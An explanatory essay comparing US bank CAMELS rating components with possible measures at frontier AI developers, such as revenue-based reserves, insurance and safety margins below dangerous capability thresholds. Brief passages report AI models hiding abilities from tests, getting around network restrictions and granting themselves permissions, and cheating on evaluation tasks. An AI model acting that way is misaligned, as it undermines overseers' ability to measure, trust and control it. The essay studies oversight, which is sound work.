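# Capital, asset quality, liquidity and sensitivity: what four bank rating components would measure at an AI developer

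## What bank examiners rate, and how the ratings might carry over

US bank supervisors use the CAMELS rating system to judge whether a bank is sound. The letters stand for six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the whole bank a composite grade on the same scale. Four of the six have at least a plausible counterpart at a company that builds the most capable AI models. The comparison below leaves out management and earnings.

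### Who rates, and on what scale

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a coordinating body of federal and state regulators, writes and recommends the definitions but examines no banks. The agencies it coordinates conduct the examinations: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the regulator of credit unions, the state supervisors, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), counts more than 8,500 institutions under the federal agencies. A bank's directors and senior managers learn its grades, which are highly confidential and not made public.

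Under the Federal Reserve's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), examiners may give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank, and the composite is not an average of the six. The composite also indicates roughly how likely a bank is to fail. Failure "appears unlikely" at 3, is a distinct possibility at 4, and is highly probable at 5. A rating worse than 2 also has consequences well before failure. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) explains that the bank can face obstacles to acquisitions and higher assessment rates, and its parent company can lose the right to expand into other financial business.

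Examiners consider financial ratios, but they decide the rating by judgment, so there is no formula to borrow. Bankers complained about subjectivity when regulators last rewrote the system, and FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) answered that "subjectivity and judgment cannot be eliminated". FFIEC also kept comparisons with similar banks out of the definitions because it feared examiners would rely on the statistics to justify a rating.

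### The four components in one small bank

An invented bank shows what each of the four components is about. The figures are illustrative and the unit could be millions of dollars.

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | Deposits | 92 |
| Loans | 60 | Capital | 8 |
| Long-term bonds | 30 | | |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

**Capital** is the 8 in the right-hand column. It is the part of the bank's funding that belongs to the owners, who get paid only after the depositors. Most confusion about bank capital comes from picturing it as money in a vault, but that money is cash, an asset the bank holds. The bank mixed the owners' 8 with the depositors' 92 and put the whole 100 into cash, loans and bonds, so no particular asset is the capital. A bank can have plenty of capital and hardly any cash, or the reverse.

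Under the 1996 text, a bank should hold capital "commensurate with the nature and extent of risks to the institution". The grade therefore depends on the bank's risks as well as the amount of capital, and a bank can exceed every legal minimum and still get a 3.

**Asset quality** concerns the left-hand column. The official definition covers "the quantity of existing and potential credit risk" in loans, investments and off-balance-sheet commitments, along with anything else that might lower the value of the assets. One ratio on the examiners' standard report page divides the items they have classified as problems by the bank's core capital plus its reserve for loan losses. If examiners classify 6 of the 60 in loans, and the bank has core capital of 8 and no reserve, the ratio is 75 percent. Asset quality is then already poor, even though no losses have occurred yet.

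Now suppose borrowers never repay loans worth 5. Loans fall to 55 and total assets to 95. The bank still owes its depositors 92, so capital drops from 8 to 3. The depositors lose nothing, because the purpose of capital is to absorb losses before they do. A second loss of the same size would leave assets of 90 against debts of 92, and the bank would be insolvent.

Under the 1996 text, a bank's **liquidity** depends on having funds "sufficient to meet its financial obligations in a timely manner". Examiners consider whether the bank can turn assets into cash without undue loss and how far it relies on funding that may be withdrawn quickly. If depositors withdraw 20 from the bank in the original balance sheet, its cash covers 10, and it must borrow the other 10 or sell assets. If it sells bonds at full price, its assets fall to 80 and its deposits to 72, but its capital stays at 8. If buyers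 sense the hurry and pay 10 percent less, the bank must sell bonds worth 11.1 to raise 10, and its capital falls by 1.1 even though no borrower has defaulted.

**Sensitivity to market risk** is the degree to which changes in interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices or share prices "can adversely affect a financial institution's earnings or economic capital". For most banks, the main risk is interest rates. When rates rise, existing bonds lose value because they pay the old, lower rate. A bond's duration gives the approximate percentage fall in its price for each one-point rise in rates. If the bank's bonds have a duration of 6, a one-point rise cuts their value by about 6 percent, which is 1.8 on holdings of 30. With the bonds valued at market prices, capital falls from 8 to 6.2. The loss may not appear in the bank's accounts, because accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at cost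 if it intends to hold them until they mature.

This last component is the newest. The 1979 system had five, and when the FFIEC proposed a sixth, a number of banks objected that examiners already took market risk into account. The council agreed, but argued that a bad grade for earnings or liquidity did not show whether market risk was the cause, and a separate grade would. It also said that interest rate risk was "not a significant problem for the industry" at the time. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 in large part because of that risk.

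### The argument over the ratings in 2026

In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed the first major changes to the 1996 definitions (Federal Register, 2026). The proposal would keep the six components and the five grades but change what it takes to justify a bad grade. It would strike the 1996 instruction to give management "special consideration" in the composite. A management grade of 3 or worse would generally require weak practices that result in "material financial risk". Weaknesses that had caused neither such risk nor visible deterioration could not, on their own, support a composite of 4. The other components would lose their broad references to management's ability to handle risk. For liquidity, examiners would instead look at how effective the bank's funds management is, including its contingency plans and cash flow forecasts.

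The council's reason was partly statistical. The agencies analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025, and the results suggested that management had influenced composites more than any other component, particularly in recent years. (A comparison that omits management therefore omits the part of the system on which examiners have leaned hardest.)

The proposal drew about 80 comments. Banking Dive reports that commenters overwhelmingly asked for more detail on "material financial risk", which the proposal did not define. They disagreed about the management component. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby for large banks, wanted it abolished or replaced. Bank regulators in California, Illinois and Kansas defended it, and the Illinois official argued that good management determines how every other component turns out. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, thought the proposal did not go far enough. He worried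 about double counting within the management component, and he did not want any single component to drive the composite rating. In 1996 the council was less worried about overlap. If one factor affected several components, it considered the result "a balanced assessment" rather than double counting.

Senators John Hickenlooper and Elizabeth Warren argued the opposing case in *Letter to FFIEC CAMELS Proposal* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, August 2026). Their example is Silicon Valley Bank, which began to exceed its own limits on interest rate risk in 2017, sold hedges that had reduced the risk, failed its liquidity stress tests, and went eight months of 2022 without a chief risk officer. By the time the problem was material and visible on the balance sheet, depositors could see it too, and they withdrew $40 billion in one day. The senators add that the banks that failed in 2008 and 2023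 all counted as "well-capitalized" immediately beforehand. They conclude that ratings must be forward-looking, which purely objective ratings cannot be.

I think that is half right, or rather, the evidence in the letter supports half of it.

The breached limits and failed stress tests were fairly objective measurements, and the first breaches came more than five years before the run. Supervisors had these numbers and were slow to act on them, as the senators concede. The lack of a risk officer is a better example of a warning that no ratio would have captured.

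On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced final revisions to CAMELS that keep the basic structure and the focus on material risk. The council can only recommend the revisions, and each agency has to adopt them. Gould welcomed the revisions and expects the OCC to issue its own proposal shortly, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). Until the OCC adopts the changes, its examiners will keep using the existing system.

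### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects several definitions of "frontier AI" and finds no agreed one. Some, like the one in the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, refer only to capability relative to today's best models. Others also require that the model could threaten public safety.

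Much of the existing oversight depends on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, such as limits on access, monitoring, and security against theft. A developer sets its thresholds, and the safeguards required at each, in a published policy called a safety framework.

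*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which concern the danger itself, and compute thresholds, which concern the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Compute is relatively easy to measure, but it is a less direct indicator of danger than capability, which is itself an imperfect guide.

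*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, scored companies' frameworks against a list of criteria. Every company scored between 0 and 10 percent on one criterion, a commitment to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. The review is probably the closest the industry has come to an examiner's grade, but it grades what companies have promised in writing, much as if a bank examiner read only the bank's lending policy and never opened a loan file.

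A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon at 50 percent means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Time horizon measures general ability to complete long tasks, and a long horizon does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

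### Who has compared AI oversight with bank supervision

Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI. He traces supervision to bank oversight and defines it by two elements. Supervisors can get non-public information by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff at every level, and they have discretion over how to respond, from an informal word to delaying a product launch. Wills proposes that the law forbid AI developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless they submit to supervision. Supervision would begin with regular reports and the spread of good practice. Supervisors could later require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

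He argues for discretion on the grounds that nobody yet knows which rules would be right and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Bank regulators went thirty years between major revisions of CAMELS, while Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models needed only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

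Wills acknowledges that supervisors may defer to companies that could pay them far more, or use their powers arbitrarily, and that a regulator that holds developers' secrets becomes a target for hackers. In the academic article behind the essay, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets both conditions. He defends an institution with supervisory powers, but his essay does not propose rating components or grades.

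Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows banking's measures. It would, for instance, require larger buffers for models that outside experts have tested less. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September 2026 for third-party evaluators embedded inside AI companies, which comes close to stationing examiners permanently at the largest banks.

In Europe, financial supervisors may reach AI companies first, by overseeing them as technology suppliers to the financial sector. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial regulators designate suppliers as critical to the sector and oversee them directly. They named 19 in 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that only does AI. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters on 2 December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and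 would probably meet the criteria in future, though he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later". Both remarks appear in CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

That would have bank supervisors overseeing AI developers, but to address a different concern. DORA treats the developer as a supplier whose outage or breach could hurt many banks at once. It does not address whether the developer's next model could help somebody make a weapon. Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested an idea that might carry over, which is to set deadlines for companies to install security patches, now that AI speeds up the discovery of flaws.

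### Three tests for a candidate

None of this settles which measure at an AI developer, if any, should count as its capital or its liquidity. Three questions help to sort the candidates. They are based on what the bank components do and don't come from a published source.

A candidate should do the same job as the bank component, and a shared name is not evidence that it does. AI companies raise enormous amounts of capital in the everyday sense, but that alone does not make them well capitalized in the examiner's sense, which is about who bears a loss first. Capital did this job in the invented bank, where a loss of 5 fell only on the owners. A candidate for capital at a developer has to stand between some harm and the people it would otherwise reach.

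One test of a measure is whether an outside examiner could apply it. A measure that only the developer can compute, by a method only the developer knows, fails this test however sensible it is. Bank examiners have a common unit, accounting rules and a legal right to see the books. At an AI developer, the common unit is often missing and access mostly depends on the company's goodwill, so Wills's first element, the power to get information, matters even to someone who doubts the second.

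A good measure should worsen when danger rises, but bank measures do not always do so. When interest rates rose by one point, the invented bank's bonds lost 1.8 in value, yet its reported capital could have stayed at 8. An examiner who looked only at that figure would have seen no change. Examiners grade sensitivity separately to catch such cases.

The second and third tests often conflict. Training compute does well on the second but only moderately on the third, because a developer that gets more capability from the same compute becomes more dangerous without the figure changing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. An experienced examiner's sense that a company has stopped listening to its own safety staff does better on the third test than the second, because it may well be the earliest warning available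 but two examiners might not agree on it.

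## Capital as money held against harm

Taken most literally, capital at an AI developer would be money. A bank should hold capital in proportion to its risks, so a developer could hold funds in proportion to the harm its models might do. Peter Chatwell, a former investment banking trader who now works on explainable AI, proposed such a rule in 2026. He compares today's AI companies to trading desks before the 2008 crisis and doubts that safety researchers who are paid partly in company shares can act as an independent check.

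### Chatwell's three tiers

Chatwell sorts models into tiers by their capability and by how much of their output someone can verify, ideally by formal proof. Each tier carries a reserve, expressed as a share of token revenue (what customers pay for the text a model reads and writes). He offers the percentages as an illustration and does not derive them from any estimate of losses.

| Tier | Outputs verified | Reserve, share of token revenue | On revenue of $70bn | On revenue of $50bn |
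|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bounded or specialised model | More than 80% | 1–3% | $0.7–2.1bn | $0.5–1.5bn |
| 2: general frontier model, audited | Some | 5–10% | $3.5–7bn | $2.5–5bn |
| 3: highly capable black box | Few or none | 20–35% or more | $14–24.5bn | $10–17.5bn |

The last two columns are illustrative calculations for OpenAI. They are based on the assumptions that all its revenue is token revenue, which overstates the base, and that the reserve is a sum held against one year's sales.

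There are two columns because the revenue figure changed. In September 2026, citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in *Scoop*. In October it emerged that OpenAI had told investors the September figure was almost $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI does not. The figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

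A change in accounting would therefore have cut the top-tier reserve by $4 billion to $7 billion without changing how dangerous the models were. An outside examiner would have to settle what counts as revenue before applying the rule.

### Capital or cash set aside

Chatwell says banks place capital at the central bank in case a risk goes wrong, and he treats capital rules as a matter of balance-sheet liquidity. Both descriptions fit cash better than capital, and cash alone may not protect victims. If a developer borrows $15 billion and leaves it in a bank account, it has more cash but no more capital. If it then goes bankrupt after an accident, its lenders will compete with the victims for the money.

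Capital in the strict sense would also give an AI developer little protection against losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that most of AI startups' assets are intangible or consist of their staff's skills. Those assets could lose much of their value in the same accident they were meant to pay for, as customers and then employees left.

Chatwell seems to want a separate fund that other creditors cannot touch. Regulators of mines and landfills call this financial assurance. Before the work starts, the operator must show that money will be available for the damage, through a trust fund, a third party's guarantee or an insurance policy.

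He argues that capital held beforehand works better than liability, which compensates people only after the event. But the two are complements. A fund pays nobody until a court ruling or a statute makes the developer liable, and without a fund, victims may win a judgment that the developer can't pay.

### The objection that AI companies do not lend

A commenter under the proposal questioned the whole comparison with banks, arguing that banks must hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, whereas AI companies do not lend and endanger the economy only indirectly. The commenter added that people who worry about AI safety mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods.

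Chatwell agreed that the non-financial harms matter more, but replied that money is the part policymakers can act on, and probably their only means of putting pressure on companies. He also considered fines, which are usually used for utilities, but expected companies not to save for them because idle money lowers the return to shareholders.

Nuclear operators, like AI developers, do not lend, yet the United States has long required them to arrange cover for accidents, which weakens the point about lending. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). Such rules exist because an accident could cost more than the company can pay. Economists call a company in that position judgment-proof,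 and it has less reason to be careful because its losses stop at bankruptcy.

The reply does not refute the commenter's other point. Money cannot undo most of the harms safety researchers fear, and it is not the only way to put pressure on a developer, since supervisors of the kind Wills proposes could order changes to a system or revoke a licence.

### Whether harm has a price

A reserve can be proportionate to harm only if someone estimates the harm. Insurers already do this for routine errors. The reinsurer Munich Re covers mistakes by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. Insurers often base such policies on simulations of how frequently a system errs.

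There is no such record of losses for catastrophes. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion. If its yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year; if it is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $5 billion a year. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has data to show which is closer to the truth. Trout and colleagues expect loss records to always lag behind the technology, because the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four months. They would rely on performance tests instead, and suggest that governments share summary scores from classified testing for weapons risks.

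Chatwell also relies on tests. He would combine formal proofs with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), behavioural evaluations and openness about how the model is built. He accepts that proof alone does not show a model is aligned.

This might put models in a sensible order of riskiness, but multiplying the resulting percentage by revenue creates two problems. A model still in testing earns nothing, so it would need no reserve, even though it can already do damage. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that Anthropic has disclosed to investors that models have got around network restrictions and granted themselves permissions. The second problem is that a developer that halved its price and sold the same number of tokens would also halve its reserve. This is plausible, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly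 50% to US$10 billion* credits aggressive price cuts with part of OpenAI's recent recovery.

### Whether the fund could cover it

Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe that causes about $100 billion of direct damage and could cost the economy several trillion if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. On revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI's top-tier reserve would pay for between 10 and 17.5 percent of the direct damage. The same report puts the health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, and the reserve would cover less than 0.2 percent of a loss that size.

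The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance startup that has a commercial interest in these numbers, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some in the industry consider the company's warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. Even if the direct damage were half as large, though, the reserve would still fall well short.

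A bigger fund would also not cover most of the loss, because people who lose income in an economic slowdown usually have nobody to sue. By the report's figures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which lives and property made up $56 billion. Much of the rest came from frightened consumers spending less.

The proposal is more likely to work for a smaller accident. Trout asked whether developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, which he chose because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay and that many startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if investors were willing to put in more money.

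His mid-2025 figures are now far too low for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue he put at about $2 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, and Reuters reports that annualized revenue passed $65 billion in July. At that level, a top-tier reserve would be $13 billion to $22.75 billion, which Anthropic could set aside immediately. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing $131 billion on hand, against commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing.

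A reserve based on revenue is smallest for small companies, which are the ones that could not pay the liability. Trout lists the French developer Mistral at about $30 million in annualized revenue. Mistral's top-tier reserve would have been $6 million to $10.5 million, against the same possible liability of $20 billion.

### Whether holding it changes conduct

A reserve too small to compensate everyone might still make developers more careful, which is the effect Chatwell mainly wants. He expects investors to value a company less if its models need large buffers, so the company would spend more on verification to drop a tier. He claims only that this would make developers take longer over their latest models, not that it would end the race between them.

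His table sets the buffer as a fixed percentage of revenue, so the buffer grows only as fast as revenue does. The table therefore does not support his claim that the buffer for a risky model will grow faster than token revenue can offset. The buffer could grow faster than revenue only if the model moved up a tier or a regulator kept raising the percentage, which the open-ended top tier would allow.

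Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash reserves at all times. He thinks the race for market share matters more, along with the leaders' belief that whoever wins it will decide humanity's future.

He calls this an intuition himself, and it concerns a flat amount. Chatwell's reserve shrinks when a model becomes easier to verify, so unlike a flat amount, it rewards improvement. On revenue of $50 billion, moving from the top tier to the middle one would free between $5 billion and $15 billion for OpenAI. But the cost of holding that money is only what it could have earned elsewhere. Assuming that is 5 percent a year, freeing $10 billion would save $500 million a year, or 1 percent of revenue. This would pay for a lot of verification work, but it probably would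 not persuade OpenAI, which Bloomberg reports is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, to hold back its best model for six months.

Pressure on individuals might do more. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested insurers could in some circumstances deny executives personal liability cover after a safety problem comes up internally. That would get executives' attention, but it would also give them a reason to discourage staff from reporting problems.

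### Insurance in place of a reserve

Chatwell thinks insurance would be less efficient than capital, because premiums could adjust in advance only if there were a derivatives market with somebody willing to sell protection. He says his view may be incomplete, and it probably is on this point, because insurers can act in advance without such a market by inspecting a customer, setting conditions or refusing cover.

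Insurance can also tie up less money. Suppose an accident that would cost $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year (again an invented figure). A company relying on its own fund has to hold the full $100 billion to be sure it can pay. An insurer that covers many unrelated risks can charge somewhat more than $1 billion a year and pay from the common pool.

Three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments of the large models on which other products run, according to Trout and colleagues, so one flaw could produce thousands of related claims at once. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company but cannot price the same failure at all of that company's customers at once.

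Developers have little insurance cover. In 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to insure itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A year later George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warns investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers are also preparing to exclude generative AI from ordinary policies, and by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law.

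A law that only required developers to insure against catastrophe would thus require them to buy cover that nobody sells. Trout wants the law to help create an insurer that would sell it. His mandate would cover only catastrophes and would encourage a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual that the developers own jointly. It would rule out pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Chatwell's reserve is close to a pure captive, since the developer covers its own risk with its own money and no outsider would lose money by misjudging that risk. In a mutual, rival developers would pay for one another's accidents, so they would want to inspect one another's operations first.

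Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argued for compulsory insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's, with strict but limited liability, partly because developers might be unable to pay. By 2025 he had concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay was not the main problem. The argument for a mutual insurer now rests more on inspection and shared safety research than on how much money it would pool.

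Even a mutual could cover only so much, because there are few developers to share the loss. Catastrophe bonds could raise that limit. Their buyers put up the full sum in advance and lose it if a defined disaster occurs, so the bonds resemble Chatwell's reserve but use outside investors' money. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that no market has formed because nobody has agreed on a trigger, and an event such as an outage at a model provider may not track insurers' losses. The same paper gives a government backstop the greatest capacity and the poorest political prospects, since no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. Trout and colleagues would rather have the government commit before a disaster, when it can still demand premiums and security requirements in return, because it would probably end up paying anyway.

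## Capital as a safety margin below a dangerous capability

A reserve pays for harm after it happens, but developers have put more work into preventing harm. They try to notice when a model is approaching a dangerous capability threshold and to have safeguards ready before it gets there. The model's remaining distance from the threshold is the safety margin, which could be a developer's capital in a less literal sense than money.

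### The margin and its errors

Call the threshold T, the model's measured capability C and the allowance for error E. The margin M is then

M = T − C − E

No developer's policy contains this formula, though several describe its parts in words. Suppose the threshold on a test of some dangerous skill is 100 points and a model scores 70, a gap of 30. If the score could be 20 points too low, the developer can count on a margin of only 10. If it could be 40 points too low, the margin is −10, and the developer can't be sure the model is below the threshold.

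OpenAI was in that position in August 2026 with Astra, an unreleased model. It announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of the two cybersecurity levels in its safety framework. Preliminary tests did not show that Astra had reached that level, but the possible error was now larger than the gap between the model's measured capability and the threshold.

One source of error is weak elicitation, which means that testers fail to bring out everything a model can do. This error always makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic (2023) conceded in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that nobody could put an upper bound on the capabilities of such models. A model trained to be harmless may refuse a dangerous task that it could do, and testers may record the refusal as inability. A model tested halfway through training has not yet had the fine-tuning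 that would bring out its skills. Anthropic also expected that a more advanced model might know enough about its situation to hide abilities from some tests.

How hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on how hard others will try. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for conservative tests because outsiders may put in far more effort than the company did. It makes an exception for AI research, where the company doesn't expect anyone to try harder than its own staff.

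Test scores are also noisy, because a test has a limited number of tasks and different tasks would have given a different score. The score can be too high or too low, but only a score that is too low matters for safety, so a cautious examiner would subtract the distance between the estimate and the top of its confidence interval from the margin. The noise gets worse when a model can do nearly everything in the test, because few tasks remain that could show where it fails.

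A correct measurement can also go out of date, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, by giving it tools, connecting several copies or training it further. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that developers should therefore repeat their risk assessments after release. Anthropic tried to allow for such improvements in advance. Under its 2023 policy, a model counted as dangerous if extra work costing less than 1 percent of its training cost could make it so. If training cost $200 million (an invented figure), the company would have to consider anything a thief could get the model to do by spending less than $2 million. Anthropic thought this sum would almost certainly be enough to remove a model's trained refusals, so the refusals did not count towards the margin.

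### The buffers in the early policies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The first policies stated the margin in units of effective compute, which is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. A better training method therefore counts as more compute.

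Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and aimed to have the tests trigger at one-sixth of the level it was worried about. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units (again invented), so the tests trigger at 100. In the worst case, a model passes at 99 units and triggers the next test at 396, leaving a safety factor of about 1.5. That factor had to cover every kind of error, as well as any training that continued during the tests. If weak elicitation hid the equivalent of a 1.6-fold increase in compute, the model would already have been past the dangerous level at the second test.

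Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, had a wider interval and a buffer of the same size. The company aimed to test after every sixfold rise, using tests it was confident a model would pass before coming within a factor of six of the threshold. With the same invented numbers, a model that narrowly fails the test at 99 units is next tested at 594, just below the threshold of 600. The buffer covered almost nothing beyond the gap between tests, unless the company set the trigger lower to be confident that models would pass in time.

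Both companies also tested at set time intervals, since fine-tuning and tools can improve a model without much extra compute. Anthropic chose an interval of three months, and Google DeepMind chose three months of fine-tuning progress.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1 percent figure. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer a model needs. Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, supported by informal estimates of how further research would change the model's performance. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly.

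| Policy | When to test or report | Distance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6x |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6x in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning | At least 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, revision of October 2024 | Every 4x in effective compute, or 6 months of later improvements | "Sufficiently far", no number |
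| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before a new model's first external release, and after material gains | "Marginally earlier", no number |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk report every 3–6 months, with extra analysis for much more capable models | No set buffer |

Google DeepMind still uses the term "safety buffer" and can test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if progress makes the buffer too small. It can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the threshold was badly set, but an outsider who sees only that it has moved can't tell whether the company corrected a mistake or just gave itself more room before the next alert.

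Anthropic was probably right that the factor of six had little scientific basis. Nobody knew how much effective compute would make a model dangerous, so nobody could tell when a model had reached a sixth of that amount. But dropping the number made the policy harder to check. An examiner with access to the training records could have established whether Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold is a matter of judgment. A CAMELS grade is too, but examiners assign it, whereas Anthropic judges its own models.

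### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union kept the term "safety margin" but set no number for it. Developers can sign its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, and one chapter covers safety for models that may pose systemic risks. According to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, before release a developer must assess each systemic risk against tiers it has fixed in advance, adjust for its safeguards, and work out a safety margin. The margin must account for the limits of the evaluations, the chance that safeguards fail, and improvements in capability after the assessment.

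The Code therefore covers weak elicitation and later improvement, which both belong in E, and also safeguards, which the formula leaves out. A developer could appear to be well below a tier only because it relied on a filter that users learn to bypass. The clause calls for a margin that suits the risk but doesn't specify its size, so two signatories could set different margins for the same model.

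In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. It still bases its management of the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI and the two companies that had early numerical buffers all use thresholds, but none now commits to a fixed distance from them.

### Error measured in doublings

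Outsiders can't see effective compute, so it is of little use to them. They can see the time horizons that METR publishes for models at a 50 percent success rate. No developer or law has set a threshold in terms of time horizons, but the published estimates show how large the error can be. Horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so a doubling is the natural unit for the margin.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. If the threshold were 128 hours, 16 hours would be three doublings below it. The upper end of METR's range is 55 hours, which is 1.8 doublings above 16. Subtracting those 1.8 doublings as an allowance for error leaves a margin of 1.2 doublings, which would last about five months at one doubling every four months.

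GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is a harder case because METR gave it two horizons in June 2026. They depend on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, or got its result in a way the task did not allow. The horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. These values are at least 4.6 doublings apart, a factor of about 24. The imaginary threshold is 3.5 doublings above 11.3 hours, so an allowance of 4.6 doublings leaves a margin of about −1.1.

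More tasks would narrow the range for Mythos Preview, but they would not settle how to score cheating. An employer who wants to know whether the model can do a week's work honestly should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about cyberattacks might not, because a model that gets around the scoring system has shown some of the skill relevant to a cyber threshold. The right value of C therefore depends on which harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

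METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the error is largest for the most capable models, whose margins matter most.

### Thresholds that have no common unit

The formula works only if the threshold and the capability are measured on the same scale, and for most real thresholds they aren't. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Test scores are evidence of whether a model meets that description, but nobody can calculate a margin by subtracting a score from it.

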